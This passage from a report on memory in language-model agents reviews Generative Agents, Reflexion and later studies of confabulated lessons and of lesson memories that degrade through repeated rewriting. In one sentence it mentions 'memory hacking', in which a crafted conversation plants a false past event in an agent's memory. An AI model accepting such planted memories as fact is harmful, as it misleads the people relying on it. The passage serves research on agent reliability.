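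*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of working memory in coding agents, reports a related fault in its own software. The software reset an item's clock whenever it automatically included that item in the prompt, so the clock no longer showed which items the agent had needed. For a later experiment, the researchers stopped these resets and adapted the Smallville score, using weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance. With these weights, the observation about the returned book would score 2.7 and the reflection 3.85, so the reflection would still rank higher even with much more emphasis on relevance.

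That experiment found no clear benefit from the adapted score. On eight coding tasks, agents that used it repeated about as many tool calls as agents with simpler rules, such as dropping the oldest items first. Eight tasks with one run each are too few to rule out a real difference, and repeated calls are only a rough sign of how well an agent works. The experiment also left out reflection.

The choice of weights can considerably change a character's apparent past. An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has students add a fourth term for a memory's emotional strength and multiply it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. An insult then outranks an equally strong compliment, all else being equal. If two agents had identical streams but only one used the extra term, they could give quite different accounts of the same week, and comparing the streams would not reveal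 a problem.

*Learning What to Remember* (2026) replaces the hand-set weights with learned ones and uses the resulting value to decide what to store and forget as well as what to retrieve. On LongMemEval, the learned weights mainly favoured reliability and relevance to the self. The Smallville score has no term for reliability, so an observation and an unreliable inference rank equally if their other values match.

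### What the raters judged

Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days and then interviewed the characters. They asked 25 questions in five categories: self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections. They recruited 100 raters online, who each watched a replay of one character's life and could read its memory stream. Each rater then saw one question from every category, with answers from five sources, and ranked the sources by how believable their answers were.

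Four sources were versions of the system with access to more or less of the stream. The fifth was a paid crowdworker who had watched the same replay, looked through the stream and answered in the character's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games:

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
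| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every pair of conditions differed significantly except the two ranked lowest. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, the full system would beat the version without reflections in about 69% of comparisons, and the version without any memory in about 93%. Reflections therefore improved the raters' rankings of the answers, but by less than the memory as a whole did.

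All four versions answered from the same two days, which the full system had generated. Park and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because a character without reflections would have lived through different days. Because the days were shared, the version without reflections could also read about conversations that reflections had shaped. The three-point gap therefore measures the benefit of reading reflections during an interview, not how the two days would have differed without them.

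Believability also differs from *fidelity*, which is agreement with what happened, because an invented detail can suit a character perfectly. The raters could have looked up each claim in the stream, but their task was only to rank the sources by believability. Large errors probably made an answer less believable, since raters would notice that it contradicted the replay, but they would have had to search the stream to catch a small one.

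In one of the paper's successes, someone asked Maria what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. The version without reflections replied that she didn't know what he liked. The full version suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, because Wolfgang was interested in it. Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, so the second answer may well have been better and accurate. But a rater who prefers confident, specific answers would also prefer such an answer if the model had made up the interest.

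### Embellishments

The researchers found invented details in the answers. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor. When asked about the election, she confirmed this and added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", though she and Sam had not discussed any such plan. Another character, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

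Both additions are confabulations. The second almost certainly came from the model's weights, which strongly link the name Adam Smith to the book. The source of the first is less clear, but candidates often make announcements, so a model could produce that sentence without any memory of one. In both cases the character did know the person and added an invented detail to something true. Park and colleagues write that complete fabrications were rare, and that characters who failed to recall an event usually admitted it.

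These errors could have arisen in the answers even if every entry in the stream was correct. The opposite error, in which retrieval misses something that the stream contains, could arise in the same way. Tom, another resident, was unsure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The software had retrieved his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he had heard about it.

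### The check of 453 answers

Park and colleagues also compared some answers with the stream. At the end of the two days, they asked all 25 characters whether they knew about Isabella's party and who was running for mayor. Thirteen characters, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew that Sam was running. For each positive answer, the researchers looked for the conversation in which the character had learned the news, and found no hallucinations. They also asked the characters whether they knew of each other. Of the 453 answers, 6 (1.3%) were hallucinated.

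The 1.3% figure measures only errors about whether a character knew of a person, so it isn't the error rate of the characters' memories in general. A similar check would pass Isabella's answer about the election, because she did know about Sam's candidacy, and would not count the announcement as an error. The figure also doesn't count omissions. Rajiv, a painter, had heard that Sam was running but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely.

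A more serious gap is that *Generative Agents* doesn't check the reflections themselves. It doesn't report how many the model wrote, how many followed from the entries they cited, or whether other entries contradicted them. It checks what characters said in interviews, but a reflection can influence plans and conversations for days without coming up in an interview.

Looking for the original conversation was a good method, because a checker who searched the whole stream might have found a reflection and counted it as proof. But this method would not catch what Park and colleagues call "memory hacking", in which a carefully written conversation convinces an agent that a past event happened when it didn't. A checker would find the conversation in the stream and approve the agent's claim.

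### Isabella's new interests

Isabella also changed over the two days. While she was planning her party, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests politely. When someone later asked Isabella whether she liked English literature, she said she was "very interested" in it. The researchers conclude that other characters' interests had shaped her own.

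Park and colleagues don't trace which entries led to this answer, but the design allows a plausible explanation. Each polite reply becomes an observation, and a model given several of them may infer that Isabella likes the subject. The software also keeps a short profile of every character, which it refreshes at regular intervals and includes in many prompts. To write the profile, it searches the stream for the character's core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about recent progress, and has the model summarise the results. An interest wrongly attributed to Isabella could enter the profile and influence later conversations, which would then add observations that seem to confirm it. They mention no citations for the profile, so it might be harder to check than a reflection.

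One of Klaus's sample answers looks similar. When asked what inspired him, he named his research and "local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature". The last two are strange interests for a sociology student, and may have come from conversations with people like John the pharmacist.

This kind of change is reasonable in a game, since people pick up interests from their friends and a character who never changed would be less believable. It is harder to defend in a personal assistant, because the assistant's profile should describe the user. If Priya politely thanks her assistant for a list of Lisbon museums and it records her as a museum enthusiast, it has mistaken politeness for a preference.

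Accuracy also matters more when an agent uses its conclusions to decide what to do next. *Always-On Agents* notes that systems which learn from their own reflections store them with no check on their truth beyond the agent's own judgement. The closest later test of such a system is *Honest Lying* (2026), which studies Reflexion, a design in which an agent writes lessons after failed attempts. It found that these agents may store a confident but wrong account of the task and reuse it on later attempts, even when events in the task contradict it.

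## Lessons from failed attempts in Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that writes a lesson after each failed attempt at a task, then tries again. Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement" because a few written sentences replace the weight changes that ordinary reinforcement learning makes after a reward.

### The loop

1. The *actor*, a language model, works on the task and produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of its actions and the observations that came back.
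2. The *evaluator* scores the trajectory. It can be another language model, a hand-written rule or a comparison with the correct answer, and the score is often just pass or fail.
3. After a failure, the *self-reflection model* reads the trajectory, the score and the lessons already in memory. It then writes a new lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. Software resets the environment, and the actor starts again with the latest lessons in its input.

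The loop ends when an attempt passes the evaluator or the agent reaches the trial limit. The memory usually holds only the last one to three lessons because context windows were small in 2023.

In the standard version for household tasks and quiz questions, the actor keeps the lesson from one attempt to the next but not the trajectory. On its second attempt, it may read that there is a lamp on desk 1, but it can't look up the step where the lamp appeared. In the programming version, the actor also receives its previous program and the test results.

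### What it achieved in 2023

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. It reports only whether a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues had the agent reflect if it had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, this agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. A baseline that restarted in the same situations but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials, with a hallucination rate of 22%. One of its common errors was acting as if it held an object it had never picked up.

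The figure of 130 includes every task the agent solved in any trial, so it isn't a success rate for single attempts. Models have also improved a lot since then. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, a 2026 model without memory completed about 94% of its ALFWorld tasks in one attempt.

### Lesson or bare trajectory?

Shinn and colleagues tested whether reflecting on a failed attempt helps an agent more than just rereading it. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and supplied the relevant passages so the model only had to reason. One version also saw its most recent trajectory, and another saw the trajectory and went through the reflection step. Reflection added 8 percentage points over the trajectory alone.

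This favours giving the model a lesson drawn from a failed attempt over giving it the bare trace. The trace contains a wrong answer and a fluent argument for it, which the model can easily repeat, while a lesson at least makes clear that something has to change.

But the 8-point difference amounts to only 8 of the 100 questions. The agent was also told after every trial whether its answer matched the official one, which a deployed agent rarely finds out. It kept at most three lessons, all about the question at hand, so the experiment can't show how well lessons work after months or on other tasks. The agent also seems to have received its reflections in addition to the trajectory, and if so, the result doesn't show that a lesson can replace a trajectory.

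*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports a broader comparison on new tasks, with three benchmarks and three models. Averaged over the nine combinations, Reflexion solved 52.9% of tasks, an agent that retrieved stored trajectories solved 53.5%, and one that retrieved only stored rules and summaries solved 49.0%. The paper's own design did best, at 59.9%. It stores trajectories, writes guidance from them for the current task when past results suggest that this helps, and then discards the guidance. So interpreting past attempts seems useful, but it's less clear that an agent should store the interpretation.

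### Guessing the cause

A long-standing problem in reinforcement learning is *credit assignment*, or working out which of many actions caused the final result. Reflexion gives this problem to a language model. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one faulty action among 30 takes almost five bits (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). The rest has to come from the trajectory or from the model's general knowledge of how such tasks go wrong. If the trajectory doesn't show which action was at fault, the model will usually write down a plausible cause anyway, because it was prompted to give one.

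Suppose Priya's assistant tries to book a dentist appointment on a clinic's website. The form only accepts phone numbers with a country code, but if the code is missing, it returns to the calendar without an error message.

| Attempt | What the assistant does | Lesson it stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks Tuesday at 9:00, enters the number without the code | "The 9:00 slot was already taken. Choose a later one." |
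| 2 | picks Tuesday at 15:00, enters the same number | "Tuesday is full. Try the following week." |
| 3 | picks the next Tuesday, enters the same number | "The clinic has no free appointments. Suggest another one." |

The trajectory contradicted the first lesson, because the calendar returned after the first attempt still showed 9:00 as free. The lesson was a reasonable guess, since slots do fill up, and on the second attempt the assistant had only the lesson, without the trajectory. It changed the time and kept the phone number, and when that failed, the failure looked like further evidence of a full calendar. By the end, the memory contained three consistent lessons, and the assistant had never tried a different phone number. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this risk self-reinforcing error, in which an agent wrongly concludes that an approach always fails, doesn't try it again,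 and so never discovers that the conclusion was wrong.

The limit of three lessons gives little protection against a mistaken one. By the time the first lesson drops out, the self-reflection model has already read it while writing the later ones. The actor also chose its later actions under that lesson's influence, so a model could infer the same mistake again from the later trajectories alone. Wang and colleagues call this second route *error reproduction*. They found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with it but don't prove that one caused the other.

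### Wrong lessons in the original examples

Some of the lessons printed in *Reflexion* look like misdiagnoses. In one task, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also is, then walks to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its lesson, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the next attempt, it goes to desk 1, still takes the mug first, switches on the lamp and succeeds. The useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location, so the success doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

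In another example, the question is about an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* who also appeared in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent looks up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film, and answers incorrectly. In its lesson, it recommends searching for Gorden Kaye. On the second attempt, it goes against this advice, looks up Sam Kelly, and answers correctly.

### When the agent writes its own tests

For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues had the model write up to six tests for each problem and used them to judge its programs. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it solved 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues attribute the weaker result on MBPP to false passes, in which a wrong program passes the model's own tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed their own tests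 were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. After a false pass, the agent stops and submits the faulty program without writing a lesson.

False failures matter more for memory, because the self-reflection model then has to explain a bug that doesn't exist. Of the programs that failed their own tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct. Shinn and colleagues still prefer this kind of error, because the model may identify the test as wrong and leave the program unchanged.

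Reflexion also reports tests on 50 hard Rust programming problems with parts of the system removed. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full system solved 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. Each 8-point difference amounts to only four problems, but the results suggest that reflection needs an outside signal to work from.

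On other tasks, reflection didn't help. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful lessons. Starchat-beta, a weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

### The same wrong diagnosis, again and again

*Honest Lying* looked for false lessons in public logs of Reflexion runs with gpt-3.5-turbo. The agent had written at least one lesson on 50 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. On 16 of these, at least half of the lessons after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, which the paper calls *frozen* memory. The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials for the frozen tasks and 1.5 for the others. In one frozen task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave.

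*Honest Lying* counts all 121 lessons on the 16 frozen tasks as confabulations because none of them named the object its task was about. This test is crude, since a lesson can be right without naming the object, or name it and still be wrong about the cause. A count of exactly zero could also mean that the analysis matched some lessons to the wrong tasks, and the paper doesn't report a check for that.

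Some tasks may have taken many trials simply because they were hard, so the researchers reran all 16 and wiped the memory before every trial. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight trials with lessons now took one trial each. This is the paper's best evidence that stored lessons did harm, though it comes from only two tasks. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten trials, and the researchers concluded that these were beyond the model's ability. However, the paper's table lists ten of those 14 as solved within ten trials in the original runs, with the faulty lessons in memory, which casts doubt on that conclusion. The same table also gives the total solved in those runs as zero. The repeated lessons are well documented, but the contradiction in the solve counts needs to be resolved before anyone relies on them.

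*MAR* (2025), a paper on reflection with several models, describes a similar case from HumanEval. A function named "double_the_difference" was supposed to return the sum of the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the lesson was that the function should double the difference of the elements, apparently a guess from the name. The next program was further from the specification than the first.

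*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures diagnosis separately from task results, using 1,821 recorded attempts from six kinds of task. Two AI models labelled the mistakes, and a human expert settled disagreements about the important ones. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each attempt contained a failure, in which steps, and what the mistake was. Both models correctly judged whether there was a failure about 94% of the time, but they got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the attempts. Diagnosis was the most common point of failure.

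Huang and colleagues also put agents in situations where they could make a similar mistake again. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the repeat in 48.5% of cases if the model had answered all three questions correctly, and in 37.3% otherwise. Their figures imply that agents avoided the repeat only about 21% of the time when the model found the right step but misdiagnosed the mistake. Some mistakes may be both easier to diagnose and easier to avoid, so this doesn't prove that wrong diagnoses cause repeats. But it is consistent with the idea that a confident lesson that identifies the right step but the wrong cause does more harm than a vague one.

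### Lessons from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models newer than GPT-4.1 and gpt-3.5-turbo on failures that were due to chance. In each of 256 invented scenarios, an agent could use either of two tools for a routine job. A log of several hundred runs showed that one tool worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. The previous run had used the better tool and failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a newer memory system that, like Reflexion, learns from failures. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

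The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson and in 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead, although they had the same log in both conditions. The effect of the lesson varied widely by model. With it, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson by Opus correctly described a single failure as "expected variance".

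The effect was about four times as large when the log didn't state that failures were independent. In those scenarios, a recent failure could indicate a current fault, so switching tools wasn't clearly irrational. The scenarios are also artificial, with one lesson and one decision each, and Nakayashiki doesn't estimate how often real agents face such a choice. But the experiment shows that some current models give a lesson more weight than the statistics it came from.

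### Remedies

An easy remedy is to change the instruction for writing lessons. Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and the rate of worse choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% with a different instruction, which was used after both successes and failures and allowed the model to state that nothing needed to change. Neither instruction made much difference for Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

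More specific feedback should also help, because it leaves the agent less to guess. *Honest Lying* replaced the agent's self-diagnosis with a simple program that searched the trajectory for repeated actions and for actions to which ALFWorld had replied "Nothing happens". The program put these into the prompt along with the task. The share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%, and 86% of lessons now named the right object. The second figure is less impressive because the prompt contained the task and asked for exact names. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 without memory, so better lessons did little to help it carry them out. In a parallel test on four programming problems, the new prompt led the agent to fail one it had solved before.

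The third approach is to keep the evidence. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* links each lesson to the original run, so the agent can look up the run before acting on a doubtful lesson. On tasks that the agent normally solves without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with linked lessons and 6.5% with the same lessons alone. Its average score across all tasks rose from 87.0 to 90.2. The linked version also had a prompt that urged the agent to check, so the gain comes from the links and the prompt together. Lessons from failed runs were useful but risky. In a Minecraft crafting test, agents that had only lessons from failed runs failed 9.3% of the tasks they could normally solve, and links reduced this to 7.1%.

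Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test a lesson before storing it. They treat it as a hypothesis that specifies when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what effect to expect. The agent temporarily uses the lesson on three sets of tasks: ones where it should help, similar-looking ones where it might mislead, and ones the agent already solves. Software stores the lesson only if it helps on the first set and does little damage on the other two. If the lesson fails only in certain situations, the system narrows its conditions once and tests it again. Tang and colleagues report a 3.6% rate of harmful lessons getting through.

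This requires tasks that an agent can repeat safely and that software can score. It would suit a coding agent with a good set of tests, but Priya's assistant can't keep booking dentist appointments to find out whether the 9:00 slot was the problem.

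## What repeated rewriting does to memories

Few assistants can test a lesson before storing it, but many can revise it later. To update a *rolling summary*, the model reads its previous summary and the latest events, then writes a new summary that replaces the old one. A *lesson bank* is a list of lessons that the model rewrites after each task or batch of tasks. The model reads the current list and the new trajectories, then returns a new list. It may keep, merge, reword or drop any entry.

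Reflexion's lessons, by contrast, keep their wording until they drop out of memory. With a rolling summary, the model reads each event only once, when it is new, and can later write about it only from its own earlier text. Each update takes little computation, because the amount to read stays about the same however long the history gets.

### How losses add up

Suppose each rewrite keeps a given detail with a probability of 0.95, regardless of what happened in earlier rewrites. The chance that the detail survives *n* rewrites is then

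0.95^*n*

which is about 0.36 after 20 rewrites. A summary made afresh from the record involves only one rewrite, so it keeps the detail with a probability of 0.95 however old the event is. When Priya said she might move to Lisbon if the job came through, her sentence had two qualifications in it. The chance that both survive 20 rewrites is about 13%.

These losses are easy to miss because they mostly affect old events. If each rewrite adds a new batch of events, after 20 batches the summary contains 36% of the details from the first batch and 95% of those from the last. Someone who compared the summary only with recent events would find few details missing.

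Summarising everything from scratch after each of 20 batches, however, means reading 210 batches in total instead of 20, and a model that condenses 20 batches at once may well lose more than 5% of the details. The formula also covers only the loss of details. A rewrite can add a false detail such as "in May", and the next rewrite is probably about as likely to copy it as a true one.

An actual memory can also lose most of its text in one rewrite, rather than 5% at a time. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a single case of this in a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model keeps rewriting a sheet of useful strategies. The agent was working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the sheet had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the sheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell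 to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without a sheet.

On the project page for a later paper on the same problem, Zhang and colleagues argue that surprising details are the most likely to disappear, because a model tends to write whatever is probable given the text so far. After enough rewrites, the memory would reflect what the model tends to write as a good lesson more than the events behind it. They don't test this explanation directly, but it fits what Bartlett saw when his readers turned canoes into boats.

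### One pass or a stream

That later paper, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, has the most direct evidence on repeated rewriting. To separate the effect of rewriting from that of bad experience, Zhang and colleagues had the models in their main tests learn from successful attempts or correct solutions. In some conditions, the model wrote its lessons in one pass over all the trajectories. In others, it received the same trajectories in successive batches and updated its lessons after each batch.

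In ALFWorld, the household simulation, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass. The single-pass lessons were even better when the model wrote them separately for each type of chore.

Streamed lessons often helped at first. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below the score without memory. In the online store WebShop, agents used Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns past trajectories into reusable routines. They succeeded 64% of the time with routines from 8 examples. With routines from 128 examples, they succeeded 20% of the time, the same rate as with no memory.

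The best-known result comes from ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles that the researchers generated in the style of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles fall into six families based on which objects the rule applies to, such as the largest object or the objects inside a frame.

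Zhang and colleagues picked 19 problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When the model updated the lessons after each problem, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round, but it kept solving at least 18 through 50 rounds when it saw all 19 solutions at every update. In this run, repeated updating did no visible harm as long as the model could see all the evidence.

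In the abstract, the researchers write that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of these problems. This seems to be a slip, because in the body of the paper the model solves about 54% and fails on about 46%. The project page repeats the mistake but gives the correct version a few paragraphs later.

Averaged over ten runs, the model solved 70.0% of the 19 problems with lessons written from the whole batch and 55.8% with streamed lessons, so the gap shrank from more than 40 points to 14. The researchers also tested all 33 problems that the model had solved at least half the time without memory. Its average on these without memory was 58.5%. If the 19 original problems were among the 33 and the model had solved them reliably, the average would have been at least 79%. The perfect score on the 19 was therefore probably partly luck, and some of the later drop would have happened anyway.

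Still, the wider test supports the main claim. With streamed lessons, average accuracy was 55.1% after one pass through the problems and 38.5% after ten, with standard deviations of about five points. Both conditions used lessons, so luck in choosing the problems can't easily explain the decline.

After the first pass, the model's average score was close to its score without memory, but it failed 11 of the 33 problems in all ten runs. That means it solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made the model more consistent, which helped on problems the lessons fitted and hurt on the rest.

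### Newer models and other systems

Zhang and colleagues also gave a general-purpose coding agent full control over its memory for 400 steps, testing it on 50 puzzles with four different models:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

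Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its score without memory, so the researchers are wrong when they write in the caption to these results that every model falls to or below its score without memory.

Comparing the best score with the last one also exaggerates the decline. Scores on 50 puzzles fluctuate, so the highest of several will usually be above the last even if performance isn't getting worse. The same applies to the paper's test of seven published memory systems, all of which fell below their peak scores in at least one setting. But GLM and DeepSeek each dropped 22 points, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

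Longer input can't explain most of the model's drop in accuracy. Padding the puzzle prompt with other problems, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points.

### How the lessons went wrong

The stored lessons suggest that one problem was misgrouping, in which the model drew a single lesson from tasks that needed different rules. For example, a lesson about keeping the objects inside a frame acquired an instruction to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the centre of its twin. Those steps belonged to two other task families, and no family combined them. The model often merged families when it had to write lessons at every step. When it was free to keep raw examples, it could eventually tell the families apart, but its store included all six only after 568 examples.

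Other lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. One ScienceWorld entry recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, which is bad advice if the task is to freeze something. The researchers compared memories written separately for each of 15 tasks with one that accumulated across all of them. The accumulated memory's total score was 203 points lower. According to a model that judged the entries, over-general lessons also built up in it about five times as fast.

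Narrow experience instead made lessons too specific. After many updates on puzzles from a single family, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on slight variations, because its lessons had become descriptions of the examples. But repetition could also make a lesson vaguer. Over 50 rewrites using the same puzzle, GPT-5-mini's lesson on recolouring the largest object went from mentioning "max size" to mentioning only the maximum of some "derived per-object numeric attribute". The solver could no longer tell from the lesson that it should look at size.

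Another lesson drifted over several versions. It began as a rule for keeping objects inside a frame and, in some puzzles, mirroring them. A later version replaced the mirroring with recolouring, and the last version replaced the recolouring with moving the objects a fixed distance. The model kept the core of the rule but apparently fitted each new optional step to the latest puzzles. Nothing in the record showed that the earlier variants had stopped being valid.

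In this run, GPT-5.4 updated its lessons from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Two of the five final entries were about shifting the strokes of "glyph-like objects", though no puzzle in the set had such a rule. Zhang and colleagues traced the invented rule to a recurring line in the failed programs that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model had treated this bug as evidence of an intended operation and written instructions for it. This is a confabulation in the sense used here, and the survival formula doesn't account for it.

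An accurate lesson can also hurt performance. After ten passes through the 19 problems, the memory in one run held only a single lesson about frames. The researchers then gave the model a puzzle that only required erasing every object of a certain colour. Without memory, the model wrote a program that passed all ten tests. With the lesson, it wrote one that looked for a frame, hollowed out whatever was inside, and passed none.

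### Which part of the update does the damage

An update involves several steps that could each cause errors. The model condenses new material, reads its old lessons while doing so, and edits them. Zhang and colleagues separated these by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it updated its lessons after every puzzle. They tested each version on 50 new puzzles after 400 steps:

| What the model could do at each update | New puzzles solved |
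|---|---|
| Add, rewrite and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model solved 38.6%, so even the fully rewritten lessons were slightly better than nothing here.

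The first and third rows both allow deletion and differ only in whether they allow rewriting. Forbidding rewrites added about 21 points. Hiding the old lessons added 20 points between the second and fourth rows. The two effects are therefore about equal, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Apart from the first and last rows, the results seem to come from single runs, where one puzzle is worth two points.

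The gap between the fourth and fifth rows is meant to show what the model loses when it first condenses a trajectory, but the raw trajectories in the fifth row contained program code. When the researchers stored raw trajectories in natural language, the score was 70.4%, almost the same as for lessons that the model wrote once and never revised. For these puzzles, the model may have lost little besides the code when it wrote a lesson.

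Hiding the old lessons isn't a practical solution, because a model that can't see them can't avoid duplicates. With updates after every eight puzzles, the version with hidden lessons accumulated nearly five times as many entries, eventually overflowed the context window, and did slightly worse than the version that could see its lessons. Larger batches did help, and a model that could rewrite freely but updated only after every 32 puzzles solved 59.0%. This fits the single-pass results, since a larger batch makes it easier to see which examples belong together.

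The researchers also tested whether the model should have to write lessons. In one condition, it had to turn each batch into lessons and discard the examples. In a second, it could choose between lessons and raw examples, and in a third, it could only keep or delete examples. When the model had a choice, it mostly kept examples. The solver did no better with only the lessons from the resulting memory than with no memory, while the examples alone gave nearly the full benefit. Disabling lessons worked as well as leaving them optional.

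Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents allowed to choose when to write lessons were twice as accurate as those forced to write them, but their ten-run figures don't show such an advantage. After 400 steps, the agent with a choice was 5.8 points ahead with updates after each puzzle, but 8.0 points behind with batches of 8 and 3.6 behind with batches of 32. The evidence for keeping examples is much stronger than the evidence for letting the model decide when to write lessons.

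### Where lessons have helped

Several systems that learn from experience do report solid gains. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, present a memory of short strategies that a model draws from both successful and failed attempts. They compare it with AWM and with Synapse, which reuses past trajectories, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites:

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
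|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Synapse | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| AWM | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank beat the stored trajectories with all three models, by four to seven points. AWM improved scores by 3.6 points with one model and made almost no difference with the others. The agent had no access to correct answers, so it had to judge for itself whether each attempt had succeeded. ReasoningBank adds new lessons to the store and never rewrites them, so it avoids the operation that did the most obvious damage in the puzzle experiments.

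ACE, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed in response to the collapse they had seen, also avoids full rewrites. Its memory is a list of separate items, each with counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes new items, and ordinary code adds them and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld, an agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% on average without memory and 59.5% when it updated an ACE memory as it worked. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its full memory, the agent scored 51.9%, so even full rewriting was better than no memory there.

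These gains depend on good feedback. An AppWorld agent can see whether its code ran, but when ACE had to learn to label financial terms without being told the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. ACE can also get worse over long streams. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its AppWorld score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini, but only 10 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Even in *Useful Memories*, lessons sometimes scored higher than trajectories. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% with ACE lessons based on correct answers, compared with 73% for the best version of the trajectory memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE lessons written without correct answers, compared with 70%. The method of comparison also favoured trajectories, because the researchers tried six versions of the trajectory memory and counted a lesson method as beaten if any of them did better.

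The researchers' "trajectory logs" in these tests weren't verbatim, either. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 had turned each attempt into a description, a cleaned-up trajectory and some strategic guidelines, which together count as a derived memory in this report's terms. The result suggests that keeping attempts separate works better than merging them, but it can't show that verbatim records work better than summaries. The puzzle experiment is better evidence for that, since it used the actual solutions.

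Raw examples also take up a lot of room. In the padding test, 1,200 puzzles with their solutions filled about 733,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold roughly 1,600. An agent that has solved more than that needs to search its store or condense it, and a search may miss the right examples if the useful pattern is spread across many of them.

These results are consistent with Reflexion, which found a gain from reflection when the model used each lesson unchanged and only on the question it came from. A streamed lesson may have gone through hundreds of updates before the agent applies it to a problem unlike any it came from. The early rise in ScienceWorld also fits this explanation, since new lessons are still close to the events they came from.

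### How hearsay turns into fact

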